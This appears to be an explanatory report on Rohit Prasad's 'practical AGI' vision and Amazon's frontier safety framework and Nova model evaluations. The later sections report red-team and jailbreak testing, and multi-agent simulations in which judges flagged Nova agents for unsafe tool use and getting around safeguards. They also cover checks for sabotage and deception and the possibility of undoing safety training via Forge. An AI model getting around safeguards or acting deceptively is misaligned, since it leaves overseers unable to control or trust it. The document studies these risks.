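Starting from the pre-training checkpoint, Amazon's retail division improved on its existing model by about 10% on the shopping version of MMLU. Its scores for general language understanding also rose, which is some evidence that the specialized training did not cause forgetting. Appian, a software company, projected that its fine-tuned Nova model would beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at writing Appian's proprietary programming language, at lower cost.

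Reddit and the retail division both tested their models, and Reddit's tests used past decisions by its own moderators. So in practice, judging a model by its usefulness meant replacing public benchmarks with private ones. This works well for a company with years of labelled decisions, but a small firm without them has little besides public benchmarks and its own impressions.

### "Practical AGI" and who said it first

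Forge was also Prasad's main example of what he called "practical AGI", one generally intelligent model that companies could turn into specialists. In the broadcast interview, he said he wished people would treat AGI as practical and not sensational. He complained to GeekWire (2025) that Silicon Valley portrayed AGI as "some kind of a god power".

Others at Amazon had already been saying similar things. In March 2024 Vishal Sharma, then a vice president for AGI there, said the future was "a personal AGI for everyone", according to Axios' *The future of AI*. He expected many systems tuned to individual needs, with Alexa as a building block. He also told an audience at SXSW that there would probably be no moment when people suddenly decided AGI had arrived, and that ten experts would explain the term in ten different ways (AI Business' *Amazon’s VP of AGI* (2024)). Prasad later made a similar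 point, telling theCUBE that a personal AI working "on your behalf is the key".

Sharma was less confident than Prasad about language models. He worried that language might be too abstract to teach an AI everything it would need for AGI, and he was interested in AI that acts in the physical world, through products such as Amazon's household robot, Astro. By December 2025 Prasad was talking mostly about companies and their software.

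Amazon also used the word "practical" in December 2024, when it announced Luan's San Francisco lab and promised "practical AI that can actually do things for us".

Luan also publicly defined AGI by computer use before Prasad did. In August 2025 he told Heath that he would say "we're basically there" when a model could "help a human do anything they want to do on a computer". Prasad described expert-level computer work as a milestone that October and offered it as a definition in December. The definitions differ slightly, because Luan had in mind a teammate that takes on delegated work, whereas Prasad compared the AI with a human expert.

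In the same August interview, Luan said a leading lab's job was to build a "factory" that keeps producing better models, and he described the reinforcement learning gyms that Prasad would discuss in October. He traced his lab's work on agents to Adept, the start-up he had led before joining Amazon. His lab was part of Prasad's organisation, so the two men may have worked out some of these ideas together. But Prasad gave his most concrete account of AGI only after Luan had given a very similar one, and he quite likely took much of it from Luan.

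### Prasad's ideas and Amazon's cloud strategy

The idea of many specialised models also suited AWS, which makes money when customers run AI on its computers, whoever built the model. At the first Nova launch, in December 2024, Jassy said that Amazon's own developers were using models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral as well as its own. He said the lesson was that there is "never going to be one tool to rule the world". Goldman quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought AWS was betting that AI would be so important that "it won't, in the end, be special at all".

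If AI does become a commodity, ranking 79th on a leaderboard matters much less, and low prices and easy customisation matter more. Forge fits this well, since customers train their models with AWS's tools and then run them on AWS. Heath called it "a very AWS-shaped view of the world". Axios had made a similar point about Sharma in 2024, noting that a personal AGI for everyone would need a lot of cloud infrastructure.

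Amazon would probably have presented its AI as useful, cheap and customisable whoever led the AGI team. Jassy was making the case for choice and low cost a year before Prasad's interviews about practical AGI, and Amazon had by then committed $8 billion to Anthropic, so it wasn't relying on Nova alone. Prasad contributed the technical argument that a good specialist model has to start as a generalist and should learn its speciality early. The cloud strategy didn't require that, since AWS could have offered small, narrow models for each industry, or only other companies' models. Amazon's teams also had practical reasons to want Forge. Prasad told Heath that Amazon built it "because our internal teams wanted Forge".

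### "The team we've called 'AGI'"

In December 2025, Jassy announced Prasad's departure in a message that Amazon published, and put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new organisation. It would cover Amazon's largest AI models, including Nova and "the team we've called 'AGI'", as well as its chips and quantum computing. That phrase did not amount to a renaming, since Jassy wrote "our AGI organization" without quotation marks further down. But its past tense and the quotation marks around "AGI" suggest that he was tired of the name.

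Amazon chose DeSantis to lead the new organisation. He had spent 27 years at the company, where he launched its main cloud computing service and later ran its data centres. Jassy said the organisation would benefit from "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software". Pieter Abbeel took over the research team that builds the base model. Jassy thanked Prasad for twelve models with "industry-leading price-performance" and for their growing use by customers, but didn't mention progress towards AGI.

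Luan left in February 2026, saying that "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*). On 22 July Amazon cut jobs in the group and closed its San Francisco site, where the lab had about 80 people at its peak, according to GeekWire.

Amazon still used the old name, AGI, when its spokesperson said it was removing roles "within parts of our AGI organization" and concentrating on the work that mattered most to customers. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* concluded that the company had stopped trying to build the smartest AI. That conclusion went too far, since Amazon was continuing its frontier model research under Abbeel, as GeekWire reported.

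Prasad's practical definition of AGI had not caught on outside the company. Reuters' report on the July job cuts, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (2026), described AGI as a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence and can operate autonomously.

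## What he and Amazon said about safety and responsible AI

Prasad and Amazon raised safety concerns that barely overlapped. Prasad talked about assistants that get facts wrong or do the wrong thing in someone's home, while Amazon wrote about biological weapons, hacking and AI that could take over AI research.

### What Prasad meant by alignment

In AI safety research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even where they can't check its work. Prasad used the word more narrowly when he spoke to Albergotti in September 2023. He said a language model needs a lot of fine-tuning, "as well as aligning so that it doesn't hallucinate", and that developers have to align it the right way, "especially when you connect it to the real world".

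His example of a customer who tells Alexa "it's hot in here" covers both concerns. Before Alexa can offer to lower the temperature, its developers have to tell the model which devices are in the house, give it a way to control them, and train it to treat a remark about the heat as a likely request. The model could make a false statement by mentioning a thermostat the customer doesn't own, or take a wrong action by turning on the oven. In his example, Alexa also asks before changing anything, which is a small safety measure, although he didn't call it one.

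Alignment of this kind makes an assistant do what the customer wants, such as cooling a room, but it does nothing to stop a customer who wants to make a poison.

### Trust, energy and jobs

Prasad told Chow in 2024 that he was pursuing "trusted and sustainable" AI. He came closest to explaining those words in December of that year, when Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked him on stage where Nova's training data came from. Prasad said Amazon used public data, its own data and data licensed from many providers. He wouldn't be more specific, but said trust with publishers was very important.

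Amazon licenses only part of its training data. It also crawls the web and generates synthetic text, according to its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon answers the question on copyright largely by promising to cover customers, without a cap, against claims over Nova's output. That promise does little for publishers whose pages Amazon crawled. Other developers were also secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average company's score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that companies disclosed least about training data and computation.

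On energy, Prasad pointed to renewable power for data centres, a carbon-capture partnership, and a new Amazon chip with 40% better price-performance than the previous one. Price-performance isn't the same as energy efficiency, though the two often improve together. Kahn then raised the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Prasad replied that the cost of each request had to keep falling because every application in the world would use inference. Such widespread use is a reason to expect total energy consumption to rise, but he didn't say whether it would.

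He was also optimistic about jobs. He told Albergotti that AGI would affect every business and that "new types of jobs are created that we can't even imagine today". He offered no evidence for this prediction. His example of progress at the Fortune event was a task that already needed fewer people. Upgrading old Java software used to take a lot of people and now took "five people in a room". He may still be right about jobs in the economy as a whole.

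According to Aspen Ideas, Prasad also sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations.

Prasad didn't mention catastrophic risk, or people losing control of an AI, in the Semafor interview, the TIME email or the Fortune talk. He came closest when he told Albergotti that "we'll have a much better planet if AGI does its things right", but he didn't say what would happen if it didn't. Neither Albergotti nor Kahn asked him about these risks, and Albergotti published an edited version of their conversation. Prasad spoke in public on many other occasions, so these three don't show that he had no view.

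### Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon was slow to say what would make a model too dangerous to release. Before the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, the organisers asked companies when they would consider further deployment unsafe. Amazon's written reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named no such conditions. The company said it compared what a malicious person could do using its Titan models, the predecessors of Nova, with what they could do using the internet alone, and had found no added risk. It also argued that researchers still lacked a shared definition of a "capability". In a policy statement from mid-2024, Amazon called public concerns about AI "understandable yet still largely abstract".

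By then Amazon had also endorsed the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which required companies to publish a policy on severe risks. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve developers had published policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework around the Paris summit of February 2025, after taking feedback from METR.

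The framework sets three "critical capability thresholds". A model crosses the weapons threshold if its instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the hacking threshold if it would let someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate building models that pose severe risks. For weapons and hacking, the model must also provide "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, though Amazon doesn't quantify "material".

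Amazon's testers first run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the outer limits of a model's dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, further training, and protection against theft of the model. Testers then check whether the safeguards work. If they don't, Amazon promises not to release the model until it has found others that do. Testing abilities before safeguards matters because a model that refuses to help with a weapon might still explain how to make one if somebody found a way around the refusal.

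If a model reaches a threshold, the testing team must tell the chief security officer, the lawyers and the senior vice president whose team built it. Amazon's senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. For Nova, the senior vice president was presumably Prasad, who held that title, so severe risk was formally part of his job in 2025.

The main gap concerns models that Amazon uses but hasn't released. Amazon promises to test models during training, but it promises to withhold only public deployment. An AI that could automate AI research would be most useful, and possibly most dangerous, inside the company that built it.

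Amazon committed to revisiting the framework at least once a year, but it doesn't seem to have changed the text while Prasad was there. The December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but only a publication entry for Amazon. Amazon's testers were still citing the original version in January 2026.

The framework also gives two examples of Amazon's investments in safety research. One was a university contest, described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, in which teams tried to break or defend AI coding assistants. The other was the San Francisco AGI lab, which Amazon has since closed.

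### Testing for weapons

Amazon has published detailed results of safety evaluations for two models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covered what was then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered a model that Amazon released on 2 December 2025 (AI Accountability Lab, *Nova 2 Lite*, 2026). The second paper appeared in January 2026, just after Prasad left. Both teams worked for Amazon and declared their model safe for public release.

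They began with written tests of dangerous knowledge. The scores below, from Krishna and colleagues, are the share of questions each model got right.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Finding the error in a lab procedure | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
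| Correcting lab procedures, open answers | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the virology test, so both newer models beat the typical expert. This shows that the models no longer lacked specialist knowledge, but it doesn't put them over the threshold, which requires a non-expert to succeed in making and using a weapon.

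Amazon then hired an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to test Premier. The firm asked the model 120 biology questions and had three experts score each answer. Premier refused 17% of the questions and deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. The report puts this failure rate at 61%. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed" an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the biological threshold.

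That is much less reassuring than the report's summary, which says that outside reviewers agreed the model was safe to release. The exercise also covered only biology, and it wasn't an uplift study as Amazon's framework defines one, because it didn't compare people who had the model with people who didn't.

Amazon did much better with Nova 2 Lite. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model was below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved how well people planned the scientific and technical side of a radiological attack. Amazon didn't say how large the improvement was, but it responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The finding shows the value of the larger study and makes the lack of expert testing on radiological weapons for Premier look like an omission.

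### Testing for hacking and AI research

Premier showed more knowledge of computer security than Nova Pro but did not solve more of the 40 practical hacking puzzles. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. Krishna and colleagues report that the model deflected these requests or that content filters stopped them, but they give no success rates.

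This departs from the framework's procedure, since a blocked answer reveals little about what the model could have done without the filter. In one puzzle, the filters stopped Premier just before it produced working attack code. In others, the authors describe its failures as "likely reflecting alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If so, Premier's maximal capability was higher than the puzzle scores show.

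Nova 2 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova Pro on the same kind of puzzle, with most of the gain on easy ones. Testers also tried it on realistic practice networks, first alone, then with extra information, and then alongside a person. They saw only a marginal benefit, in cloud security.

Amazon tested Premier's AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. One task gives the AI a language model with a corrupted layer to repair. Premier correctly worked out the damaged model's width and number of layers from the error messages and rebuilt the model, but its submission crashed during scoring. METR reviewed the transcripts of six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution.

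Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal while other models judged their conduct. The judges flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, against 17.4% of Nova Pro's, for behaviour such as using tools unsafely or getting around safeguards. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's more complex interactions and say that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. But the threshold concerns automated research, and an agent can get around safeguards without being near it. Because Amazon sells agents, it should have explained more fully why the rate nearly doubled.

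METR looked for sabotage and deception in the simulations and found none, but noted that content filters had been running and recommended repeating some tests without them. It judged both models to be below the AI research threshold. For Nova 2 Lite, it based this "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us", so it was checking Amazon's work more than running its own tests. It had also asked about the delay between Amazon's internal use of the model and its public release, which is relevant to the gap in the framework.

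### How outsiders rated Amazon

Amazon's strongest results from outside testers were on ordinary harmful content. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* reports that the testing company PRISM Eval needed an average of 43 attempts to get harmful content from Premier, compared with 37.7 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 9.9 for Claude 3.7. Premier was less resistant than Nova Pro, a less capable Amazon model, which took 52 attempts. A second company, ActiveFence, flagged 12.0% of Premier's answers, compared with 20.6% of Claude 3.7's and 22.4% of GPT-4.1's. Amazon chose the testers and published the results. It didn't report how often Premier refused harmless requests, and a model can score well on these tests by refusing too much.

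The safety group SaferAI was more critical of the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards. Amazon's lowest score was 11%, for identifying risks.

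Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and they acknowledge that this can underrate a company that does more than it writes down. Amazon could reasonably argue that it was underrated in this way. In its G7 report, it cited the Premier evaluation, with Nemesys and METR as outside reviewers, as evidence of its practice, and the 800-person study came later still. But this evidence doesn't resolve the complaint about vague thresholds, because even a careful test can't determine whether uplift is "material" if nobody has defined how much uplift counts.

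The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the best-known AI safety scorecard, did not grade Amazon. It graded nine other companies, with results ranging from a C+ for Anthropic to failing grades for three companies.

### Practical AGI and severe risk

Prasad's 2025 standard for AGI was expert-level computer work, which includes finding security flaws and doing most AI research. An AI with expert skill in both would almost certainly cross Amazon's hacking threshold, since it could do the hard part of an attack for a moderately skilled attacker. It would also be much of the way to the AI research threshold, which requires full automation. So the AGI that Prasad called practical is close to being too dangerous, under Amazon's own policy, to release without extra safeguards.

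Prasad's measure of success, ease of building, also means letting people do things they have no training for. Amazon's framework calls this uplift, and the tests are meant to detect the danger it poses in weapons and hacking. A model that takes little skill to use helps both a teenager building an app and a stranger planning an attack.

Prasad could have believed, without contradiction, that AGI would be both practical and dangerous. The models he was selling scored below the thresholds in Amazon's tests, so he had reason to present them as useful tools. He was less justified in mocking the idea of AGI as a "god power" while Amazon was testing for AI that could replace its makers.

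Nova Forge also makes it harder for Amazon to keep its promise in the framework to train models so that malicious customers can't easily undo their safety training. A Forge customer can start from the pre-training checkpoint, which Amazon saves before most of that safety training. For customers who do, Amazon has to rely on other protections, such as cleaning the original data, filtering the finished model's output, and knowing who the customer is.
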